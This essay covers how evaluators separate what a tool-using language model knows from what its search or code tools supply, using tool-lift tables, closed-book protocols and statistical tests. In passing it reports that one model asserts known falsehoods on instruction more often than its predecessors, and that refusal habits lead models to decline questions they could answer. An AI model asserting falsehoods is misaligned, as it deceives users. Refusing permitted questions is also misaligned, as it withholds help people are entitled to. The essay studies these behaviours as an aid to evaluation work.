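# Separating what a language model believes from what its tools supply in evaluations

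## What a tool-using model's answer shows, and what it leaves open

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers now routinely connect these models to tools such as search engines, web browsers and code interpreters, which make the models more useful but their test scores harder to interpret. When a model with a search engine gets a question right, the answer may come from its training, from a web page it just retrieved, or from both. Evaluators, who test models for developers, governments or customers, often need to know which.

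Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a headline score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The score therefore measures the combined performance of the model, its tools and the software that connects them.

The natural move is to subtract a score without tools. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a vendor's blog post that relays Anthropic's benchmark table, has Claude Fable 5 at 59.0% without tools. But Fable 5 is two releases older than Fable 5.2, so the 15-point gap mixes whatever the tools added with whatever Anthropic improved in the model. A fair subtraction needs the same model under both conditions. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, and three models of about the same period, both scores are available in a set of third-party notes titled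 *Humanity’s Last Exam*:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |

The last column shows the tool lift, which is the score with tools minus the score without them on the same questions. The lift may be smaller than expected, since each model reaches at least three quarters of its with-tools score without them. Tools also change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by more than four points without tools, but trails both with them. A buyer and a researcher studying what models learn in training could therefore reasonably judge different models to be the best from the same table.

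In the runs with tools, Mythos Preview could search, fetch pages and run code. The software also compressed its working text every 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), up to 3 million tokens in total. That allowance let the model work on a question for longer, which may have produced part of the lift regardless of what the tools found.

### One tool call, step by step

Which chemical element did the French physicist Marguerite Perey discover in 1939? This question has a short, settled answer, francium. A model with a search tool handles such a question roughly as follows.

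1. The connecting software assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will process. It puts in the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the question.
2. The model generates either an answer or a request to use a tool. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, drive this choice, but so do the instructions. A line such as "always search before answering" can set off a search for something the model would have got right anyway.
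3. If the model requests a search, it also writes the query. The wording comes from the weights as well, and a good query often takes some knowledge of the subject.
4. The software runs the request, alters it or blocks it. The search engine then selects and ranks pages, and here the result depends on the tool.
5. The software places the tool return (the text or data that the tool sends back) into the context, often after shortening it.
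6. The model generates again, this time from the question and the return together. It may write another query, in which case the loop repeats, or a final answer, which a grader marks. The grader is often another language model.

Step 5 matters most for what follows. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) describes tool outputs as bypassing the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each piece of text to the others, unless something explicitly feeds them back in. In the loop above, the software always does this. A search result therefore influences the answer in the same way as a sentence typed by the user, and a false result can do so too. The answer's wording doesn't show which parts the model took from the tool output and which it would have written without it.

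The connecting software gets the least attention of the three, but it can make a surprising difference to results and even change which model answers. Anthropic shipped Claude Fable 5 with safety filters and an optional mechanism that passes flagged messages to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran its collection of benchmarks with the mechanism switched on, the older model stepped in on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam and refused 9% of the questions. Across the independent tests that the article covers, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older model's answers counted, but with the same weights it dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures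 or measured the two models separately. Artificial Analysis' listing for the current model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, carries the label "Max, Default Fallback", which shows that the score belongs to a model combined with an effort setting and a rule for handing over to another model.

### Four routes to the same correct answer

Suppose the model answers "francium" and is marked correct. It may have recalled the answer without searching, but the evaluation still records the result under "with tools".

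The model may instead have recalled the answer and then searched to confirm it. In that case, "francium" appears in its reasoning before the first search, and the query already contains the answer, as in "Marguerite Perey francium discovery".

In discovery, by contrast, the model searches for "Marguerite Perey 1939 element", and "francium" first appears in the tool return. The search engine supplied the fact, and the model wrote a sensible query and picked the right word from the results.

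Finally, the model may search for the whole question, find a page that reproduces the test with its answers, and copy one. Evaluators try to prevent and detect this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report published with the models, puts Humanity's Last Exam under "agentic search" and lists the blocked sources in an appendix. In the Mythos Preview runs, a second model checked the transcripts for signs of copying, and confirmed cases were counted as wrong.

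Only discovery shows that the system can find out something the model did not already have. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search the web, examined how common discovery is by tracing where the key information in each search query first appeared. A query counted as model-originated if that information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it appeared first in retrieved text. The test used a fixed library of documents built around BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions. For every model in this part of the study, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search, even though the models had read more by then.

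The same study tested six recent models on four benchmarks without tools. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, which is more lenient than normal scoring, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table above. On Humanity's Last Exam, adding tools raised the scores of three of the models by only 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that search agents often use the web to check what they already know.

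That seems broadly right, but the query counts can mislead in both directions. A query that starts from the model's own reasoning may start from a guess rather than knowledge, since guessing is a perfectly good way to search when one has no idea of the answer. And a model that would have said "francium" without hesitation can still type the neutral query, so its log will look just like that of a model that found the answer by searching. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs more than the log. They also need the closed-book answer, which is the one the model gives with no tools and no supplied documents.

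Cheng and colleagues express this comparison by writing *f*(*q*) for the model's answer to a question *q* from memory and *f*(*q*; *T*) for its answer using a set of tools *T*. They study conflicts, where *f*(*q*) ≠ *f*(*q*; *T*), but the cases of agreement are just as informative here. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the larger models they tested, both answers were correct on 72.7% of test items, only the tool-based answer on 6.2%, and only the answer from memory on 3.3%. So the model could also answer from memory more than nine in ten of the questions it answered correctly with tools, and it occasionally got a question wrong with tools that it got right without them. These figures need some caution because DeepSeek-V3 is an old model by now, the tests were mostly exam-style questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the experimenters separated the two conditions by telling the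 model to use only its memory or only its tools. They discarded responses that disobeyed, but instructing a model not to use a tool is less reliable than removing the tool.

### What "belief" can mean for a model

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights without any supplied text. It includes both facts the model can recall and conclusions it can work out, which matters for a test like Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers take reasoning. A latent belief is a narrower concept. It is the answer a model holds stably in its weights and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text), whether or not it states that answer. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a particular way in a certain kind of situation, for instance to refuse, to hedge, or to defer to a search result.

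Even without tools, scores mix what a model knows with how readily it answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy is slightly lower, within the margin of error. Its higher count of correct answers doesn't show that it knows more, because it may just be more willing to answer.

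Sceptics argue that a language model produces likely text, which is not the same as true text, so talk of what it believes is at best a loose metaphor. In their 2023 paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that predicting text does not rule out belief, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. They tested two methods for reading beliefs out of a model's activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. In later work they proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like: accuracy, coherence with the model's other representations, uniformity across subject matter, and use by the model in producing its output.

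Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a warning that bears directly on tools: a model's answer may not reveal a choice it made earlier. The text so far determines the model's state, the state determines a score for each possible next token, and a selection rule then picks one, sometimes at random. Suppose we tell a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later we ask for the number, and it answers "7". It may not have chosen 7 at the start, since our question changed the text, and therefore the state, before it answered. Shkolnikov points out that if we repeat the game with all randomness switched off until the last reply, every run is in an identical state up to that point, but the last replies may still vary. If they do, no particular run can have settled on its own number earlier.

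Once a model has searched, asking whether it already knew the answer gives poor evidence of what it knew beforehand, because it generates its reply with the search result in context. The evaluator has to get the closed-book answer from a separate conversation in which the tool was never used. Any single answer is also unreliable evidence, because outputs are sampled at random, and a model that strongly favours one answer can still produce another on a given run.

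Shkolnikov does not claim that models lack belief-like states, and an evaluator can use the word "belief" without settling the philosophical questions. In this modest sense, a model believes Perey discovered francium if it gives that answer across rewordings and repeated runs with no tool return in the context. It should also answer related questions consistently (who discovered element 87?) and use the fact when a larger task depends on it. Belief in this sense does not imply consciousness or human-like understanding, and it can be a matter of degree. A model that answers "francium" in six runs out of ten and "radium" in the other four has something weaker than a belief, and the evaluator should report both counts.

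### Two aims of evaluation

A test can legitimately aim to measure either the deployed system or what the model itself believes. Tools belong in a test of the deployed system, and removing them would make it less realistic. When the aim is to learn what the model believes, tools are a confounder because they change the score for reasons unrelated to the model's weights.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the Fable 5.1 system card. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic chooses between them for each test. It uses Mythos to measure the model's "underlying capabilities" and Fable to measure the "general-access user experience". That choice is about whether to test with safeguards on or off, but evaluators face the same choice with tools.

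Decisions about a product call for the system-level test. A firm choosing a research assistant should care very little whether a right answer came from the weights or from the web, as long as the web will remain available. Much the same is true when judging how far a system could help someone do harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Mythos 5.2 system card about trials in which people worked through difficult scientific scenarios with the model. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. An estimate of how much help people get today should include the effect of those problems. That estimate could soon be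 out of date, though, because a better interface could improve the result without any change to the weights.

Other decisions depend on the model itself, apart from its tools. A developer that filters dangerous material out of the training data needs to know whether the filtering worked, and it can't tell from a test in which the model can look the material up. A developer that publishes its weights cannot predict which tools other people will attach, so a score with its own tools is a poor guide to what it is releasing. Honesty testing also depends on what the model itself believes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false" more often than other recent Claude models do. Supporting that finding takes independent evidence of those beliefs. Shkolnikov cites Cooney, Africa and Irving for a similar requirement, that researchers evaluating a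 lie detector need models they can show to hold information contrary to what those models say. A model that repeats a falsehood from a web page it found with a search tool may be misinformed rather than lying.

Some decisions require testing a model both with and without its tools. A hospital that connects a model to a drug database needs the system-level score for normal use, but it also needs to know how the model answers dosing questions from memory when the database times out. For dangerous knowledge, comparing the two results helps evaluators choose a remedy. Restricting the search tool may be enough if the system gets the material only through search, but it won't remove material the model already holds in its weights.

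## Finding out what the model holds without its tools

Getting a reliable closed-book answer takes more than telling the model not to search. A tool left in the request, an awkward wording or one unlucky sample can each change which questions a model seems to know. A careful procedure looks like this:

1. Delete the tool definitions from the request, along with any instruction that mentions tools, and switch off any search that the provider runs on its own servers. Check the log afterwards for calls.
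2. Open a new conversation for every attempt, with no documents, saved memories or earlier answers in the context.
3. Ask the question in several wordings, and vary the instructions around it too.
4. Ask for a free-form answer. In separate conversations, offer the same question as multiple choice, with the options in a different order each time.
5. Repeat every version several times, with the same model version and the same room for reasoning as in the run with tools.
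6. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and write down what the wrong answers were.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for 13 models, asking ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They put the cost at about $500 for a frontier model, which is cheap for AI testing.

Some studies, such as Cheng and colleagues', replace step 1 with an instruction not to use the tools and discard the responses that disobey. That may bias the sample, because a model could be more likely to call a tool on questions it finds hard. The tool definitions are also text in the context, so they can affect an answer even when the model makes no call. Deleting the definitions solves both problems, though it doesn't remove the habit of searching. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found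 that models' reasoning still often contained plans for searches when search was disabled. Reading some of that reasoning is worthwhile, in case a model has also made up the results.

The effect of wording seems to depend on which part of the prompt varies. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. In *MemToC*, a benchmark of conflicts between memory and tools, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and reworded the instructions. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, two of their three wordings left only 6 to 13 eligible questions in the relevant categories, out of 542. That is an extreme case, since a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. But a stable overall score can also hide changes in individual answers, because those that go from right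 to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right.

Evaluators need to decide separately how to handle abstentions. Varlamov and colleagues required a best guess, which lets the grader mark every answer but counts lucky guesses as memory. When they allowed "I don't know", models prone to refusing left some categories nearly empty. Calderon and colleagues leave out abstentions and answers at the wrong level of detail, then divide the number of correct answers by the number of correct and incorrect ones. A model with three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four excluded responses therefore scores 0.75, but a model with one correct answer and seven abstentions scores 1. These exclusions made up less than 5% of their responses, so they hardly matter for their results, but the score could badly mislead an evaluator whose model refuses often.

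Some questions have more than one right answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test of obscure facts, grades a response as complete recall if it gives all the right answers and partial recall if it gives only some of them. A response with any wrong answer fails. The partial grade distinguishes a model that knows some of the answers from one that knows none.

### Deciding that the model holds an answer

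The evaluator still needs a rule for turning repeated answers into a verdict, and recent studies use quite different ones. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, accept a question if the model answers it correctly without tools in at least two of three independent attempts. They use the rule to find questions on which a false tool result could overturn a correct answer.

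*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice and keeps a question only if each of its five models answers it correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 142 suitable questions in psychology, economics and health, 86 passed. This filter makes the comparison fair, because all five models then face the same questions, but it excludes any fact that only the strongest model knows.

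A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly when it recognises a fact but can't produce it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig, but can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts that GPT-5 had stored (by a test described below), it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With four options, reverse questions were no harder than the original ones for any of the 13 models.

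Guessing is another problem. A model that picks at random from four options will get at least two out of three right about 16% of the time. If the order of the options never changes, a model that always picks B will pass every question where B is correct.

An evaluator can screen out many of these guesses by requiring the free-form answer and the multiple-choice pick to agree. This also excludes facts the model can pick from the options but can't produce in a free-form answer, which someone testing for dangerous knowledge would probably want to count. Some disagreements will also be grading errors. If a model writes "element 87" and then picks "francium", a strict grader may record a disagreement even though both answers name the same element.

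Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, look for consistency instead of correctness. They took questions with two or more acceptable answers and asked the model whether each candidate answer was correct. A question counted only if the model accepted the same single answer under every prompt variation and rejected the alternatives. This is an advantage for studying belief, because a rule that counts correct answers doesn't distinguish a false belief from no belief. For example, a model that answers "radium" every time someone asks what Marguerite Perey discovered holds a false belief, but that rule would group the question with those on which the model has no belief.

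However, the rule is very strict. Out of more than 13,600 questions, it left 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, so results for the two models come from very different sets of questions. Sun and colleagues call the surviving set a conservative lower bound on what a model believes.

The test can also count an answer as held when it isn't. Models tend to agree with whatever answer the user proposes, and requiring them to reject the alternatives reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues also turned off randomness, so the model gave its most likely reply every time, and a 51% preference for "yes" looked the same as a 99% preference. The accepted answers did not always carry over to multiple-choice versions, where Mistral-7B chose the answer it supposedly held only about 63% of the time, even when given a supporting passage.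 GPT-5.2 did so 89% of the time.

### How often two out of three gets it wrong

Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It passes the two-of-three rule if all three answers are correct, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Its total probability of passing is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

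The model passes with probability 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648 when *p* = 0.6, and with probability 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216 when *p* = 0.3. So the rule rejects more than a third of the questions that such a model gets right 60% of the time, and accepts more than a fifth of those it gets right 30% of the time.

The same calculation for other rules gives these probabilities of passing:

| Correct answers required | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
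|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.972 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.995 |
| 8 of 15 | 0.050 | 0.787 | over 0.999 |
| 13 of 25 | 0.017 | 0.846 | over 0.999 |
| 10 of 10 | under 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.349 |

Suppose a test has 100 questions that the model answers correctly with probability *p* = 0.3 and 100 with *p* = 0.6. If a question counts as "known" when the model gets it right in at least two of three attempts, about 22 questions from the first group and 65 from the second pass, so a quarter of the "known" questions are ones the model usually gets wrong. Requiring a majority of 25 attempts lowers that share to about 2%.

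Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers and require more than half to be correct, which means five of eight when all the answers count. A tie fails, so a question at *p* = 0.6 is slightly less likely to pass than under a two-of-three rule. They also require the model to pass on four versions of the question, two in each direction. They found that eight samples estimate the share of facts above the threshold to within about half a percentage point. That precision applies to the share across 2,150 facts, and the verdict on any single question is much less reliable.

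Taking more samples doesn't always help. If the model gets a question right exactly half the time, it will pass a majority vote over an odd number of samples half the time, however many the evaluator takes. Repeating a misleading wording 25 times also doesn't make it less misleading, so it is usually better to spread the attempts over several wordings.

### Why a tool call is poor evidence of ignorance

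A study from May 2026 suggests that it is often wrong to assume a model calls a tool when it doesn't know the answer, though assuming this would take much less work than testing the model without its tools. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

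Each model first answered every question ten times without tools, with moderate randomness. If all ten answers were correct, the researchers labelled the tool unnecessary for that model and question. Otherwise, they labelled it necessary. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool, depending on the question, and recorded whether it made a call. Depending on the model, it either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions.

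Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,964 arithmetic problems, but it had solved 1,526 of them (78%) in ten out of ten attempts without help. Llama-3.2-3B tended to make the opposite mistake. It answered 2,874 problems without the calculator, including 1,559 that it had got wrong at least once. A model's habits in one subject don't carry over to another. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B skipped 146 searches it needed and made 108 unnecessary ones.

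The ten-out-of-ten standard probably exaggerates how often models fail to call a tool they need. As the table shows, a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will miss that standard about two times in three, yet answering such a question directly is hardly a mistake. More runs make the standard stricter. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues went from 5 runs to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. The strict standard also makes the count of unnecessary calls more convincing, although a call on a question the model can already answer may just be a sensible check.

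These models are small and old, but there is similar evidence from a commercial system. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested models with built-in web search on 783 questions about facts from before their knowledge cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of these questions, including 243 (36%) that it answered correctly with search disabled. Its choices were still somewhat informative, since it got about 79% right on the questions it chose not to search. Kale asked each question only once per condition, so some of the 243 correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

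Asking the model whether it needs a tool doesn't work well either. Cheng, Fan and colleagues compared the models' yes-or-no replies with their measured need, and the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.24. One model said "no" to every TruthfulQA question. On 18–49% of questions, asking also changed whether the models then called the tool.

### Why a wrong answer does not prove ignorance

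A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. To test whether models had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave each one the Wikipedia text leading up to it and had the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when asked ordinary questions without a chance to reason first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts.

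The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited. The storage figures could be a little high because the lead-in text may help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, much of what looks like ignorance in these models is probably a failure of recall.

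Letting a model reason before it answers greatly improves its recall of facts, surprisingly even on questions that need no reasoning. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer.

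If reasoning is off in the closed-book run but on in the run with tools, the measured tool lift will include gains from facts the model could have recalled without tools.

More room to reason also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invented facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. Their main measure counts a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts is correct. This works well for finding out which answers a model can produce, but one success in 100 is very weak evidence that the model holds the answer.

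Refusal habits can hide knowledge too. A model may decline a question about drug doses that it would answer correctly if pressed, because post-training made it cautious. Comparing a prompt that requires a best guess with one that permits "I don't know" will expose some of these cases, though a model may refuse both. Researchers have also found answers in a model's activations that it never produces in words, which questioning would not reveal. An evaluator should therefore record a failed question as "not recalled under these conditions" and list the conditions, including the format and the reasoning setting.

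### Knowledge cutoffs and facts that change

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If someone asks who the chancellor of Germany is and the model answers "Olaf Scholz", the answer is out of date, but the model clearly holds it. Marking the answer wrong would lose that information. It is better to grade it as "formerly correct" and also ask a dated version of the question, such as "Who was chancellor of Germany in January 2024?" The dated question tests what the model learned, while the undated one also tests whether it allows for the time that has passed since its cutoff.

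Questions about stable facts make the cleanest baseline, and Calderon and colleagues used only facts that don't change over time. If that is too restrictive, an evaluator can report results separately by how quickly the answers change. Yang and colleagues used a dated snapshot of FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled this way. Their snapshot had 147 questions whose answers never change, 127 whose answers change slowly and 144 whose answers change fast.

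Facts from after the training cutoff can be used to check the procedure. Kale took 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained and rewrote them in the present tense. For example, a question about a company's chief executive in 2021 became a question about the current one. A closed-book model should get these wrong or abstain. If it gets many right, a tool may still be running, the stated cutoff may be wrong, or the questions may be too easy to guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 had search available but did not use it on 26 of the 288 questions, and it got all 26 wrong.

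## Removing and replacing the tools

Once evaluators have a reliable closed-book baseline, they can add the tools back one piece at a time and see which piece changes the answers. The full set of conditions, all run with the same model on the same questions, looks like this:

| Condition | What the model gets | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question alone | What the model can produce from its weights |
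| Tools described but disabled | Tool descriptions, and a blank or an error in reply to every call | The effect of the descriptions and the calling format |
| Irrelevant returns | Working calls that bring back off-topic text | The effect of extra text and extra rounds of work |
| Evidence-blocked search | A working search engine whose library lacks every document supporting the right answer | What the model does when it finds related pages but no support |
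| Recorded correct returns | The useful results of an earlier search, pasted into the prompt | How well the model uses evidence, apart from finding it |
| Full tools | The normal system | The combined result |
| Another search provider | The normal system with a different search engine | How much depends on that particular engine |

None of these conditions plants a false answer, which would test the model's trust in its tools instead.

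Suppose a model answers "francium" to the question about Marguerite Perey when it has no tools, but "radium" when the prompt describes a search tool that doesn't work. The search engine can't have caused the error, because it returned nothing. If another model answers correctly only when the evaluator pastes in a page about Perey, it can use the evidence but is failing to find it.

Recorded tool outputs help only if they contain what the model still needs. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two reasoning models completed a step of a long problem by writing and running a program. The experimenters then left the program and its output in the context but told the models they could run no more code. Accuracy never rose above 0.4%, even though the models could revise their answers. Having a working program to read made almost no difference, so the earlier benefit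 must have come from running code.

Evidence-blocked search requires a fixed library of documents, because evaluators can't delete pages from the live web. *REDSearcher* (2026), a project that trains search agents, built a library of tens of millions of documents from Wikipedia and saved web pages. The library was meant to have the same interface as a real search engine, all the evidence needed to answer the questions, and enough unrelated material to make searching realistically hard. An evaluator who blocks evidence removes some or all of that evidence but should keep the realistic interface and the unrelated material.

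### What a tool lift hides

Tool lift is the difference between two totals, so it doesn't show what happened to individual questions. An item-level table sorts them into four groups:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | Kept | Lost |
| **Wrong without tools** | Gained | Never correct |

Tool lift is the score with tools (kept plus gained) minus the closed-book score (kept plus lost). The kept questions cancel, so tool lift equals gained minus lost.

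*LiveBrowseComp* reports a closed-book score of 44.5% on BrowseComp for MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and a lift of 28.5 points with tools, for a total of 73.0%. These totals limit the sizes of the four groups but don't determine them. The model got 27.0% of questions wrong with tools, so it can have got at most 27.0% right only without them. The share it got right only with tools must be 28.5 points larger than that share, so it is between 28.5% and 55.5%.

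If the model lost nothing, searching never made it miss a question it could have answered from memory. If it lost 27.0 points, searching made it miss about three in five of the questions it could have answered from memory, and it could have answered every question it missed by not searching. These would be very different systems with the same lift. Evaluators can tell them apart without running more tests if they save the results for each question.

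The gained and lost questions also determine whether a lift could be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the kept and never-correct questions. If the tool made no difference, each question that changed would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let *n* be the number of questions that changed and *m* the smaller of the two counts, gained or lost. The exact two-sided *p*-value is then

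*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and any result above 1 counts as 1. On a test of 100 questions, a lift of ten points made up of 10 gained and 0 lost gives *p* = 0.002. The same lift made up of 30 gained and 20 lost gives *p* = 0.20, which is weak evidence that the tool helped at all.

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about computer-science papers, used this test to compare models with one another. On 226 questions for which Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both read the right papers, Gemini alone was correct on 20 and Sonnet alone on 3. The sum in the brackets is 2,048, so *p* = 2 × 2,048 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0005. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 split their disagreements 24 to 16, which gives *p* = 0.27.

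Randomness also moves questions between the groups. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly under both conditions, it will "lose" the question 24% of the time and "gain" it 24% of the time, even if the tool has no effect. A raw count of lost questions doesn't account for this, but McNemar's test does, because it compares losses with gains and random changes produce both equally often. Running the no-tools condition twice shows how many questions change by chance. When Park and colleagues ran their full test three times, GPT-5.3 Codex scored between 81.0% and 82.5%, but Gemma 4 31B ranged from 58.1% to 64.8%, so a five-point gain in a single run of Gemma would be weak evidence that a tool helped.

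The scoring rule also affects how large the tools' effect appears. *LiveBrowseComp* reports its lifts under pass@4, which counts a question as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. A model with probability *p* of success on each attempt passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, so a model that answers a question correctly one time in five passes it 59% of the time. This makes closed-book knowledge look more reliable than it is. It also hides losses caused by tools. If tools cut a model's chance of success on a question from 90% to 40%, it still passes 87% of the time.

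MiniMax M2.5's score with tools falls from 73.0% to 60.4% when averaged over four attempts. Its average closed-book score must be between 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once in four attempts, and 44.5%, if it got them right every time. The lift from tools in the average score could therefore be between 15.9 and 49.3 points.

### When search cannot find the answer

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, makes the strongest case that models can score well on search benchmarks from memory. Without search, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on the Chinese-language version of BrowseComp, and Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

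Models with higher closed-book scores did not necessarily gain more from tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp closed-book, less than half of MiniMax M2.5's score, but tools added 49.4 points and brought it within about three points of MiniMax. Part of that gain may not come from search. The experimenters switched off DeepSeek's reasoning for the closed-book run, which probably lowered its baseline, but left reasoning on for several other models.

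They then tried evidence-blocked search, using a version of BrowseComp that comes with a fixed library of labelled documents. They removed every document that contained or supported the answer and left in the irrelevant ones, along with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The models could search as usual. The scores below are pass@4:

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence-blocked | Fall (points) |
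|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 36.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 16.9 |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 19.9 |

All six models did much worse with a search engine that couldn't find the answer than with no search engine at all. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as further evidence that agents search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and struggle to proceed when they find no confirmation.

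The search logs partly support this. The models based most of their queries on their own reasoning and often ignored good evidence they found. The study counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By that measure, GLM 5.1 used 24.7% of the supporting documents it retrieved, and DeepSeek v3.2, the best of the four models tested, used 32.2%. This measure probably undercounts a little, because a model might return to a document later.

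However, there are at least two other explanations for the fall. Perhaps the hard negatives misled the models. Removing the good documents but leaving these in makes the library unusually unreliable. A model that changes its answer after reading several plausible pages would be responding to evidence, even if the evidence is bad, which is almost the opposite of searching only to confirm what it already believes.

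The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default prompt for search runs told them to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". If a model's best guess was right but its search found no support for it, the model might give that answer in the closed-book run and withhold it in the search run, so the two scores would differ even if its belief hadn't changed.

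Two further runs could help show why the scores fell. One would remove the hard negatives and leave only irrelevant documents. The other would ask for a best guess in both conditions. If the scores returned to near the closed-book level, we would know that most of the fall came from misleading documents in the first run or cautious instructions in the second.

The fall also counts against the strongest version of the claim. An agent that firmly held an answer and searched only to confirm it should usually repeat that answer when the search returned nothing. These models mostly didn't, so they may not have held their answers firmly, which pass@4 would not reveal. The closed-book results are convincing evidence that memory could account for a large share of scores on these benchmarks, but the blocked-search results are much weaker evidence about why models search.

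### Questions too recent to remember

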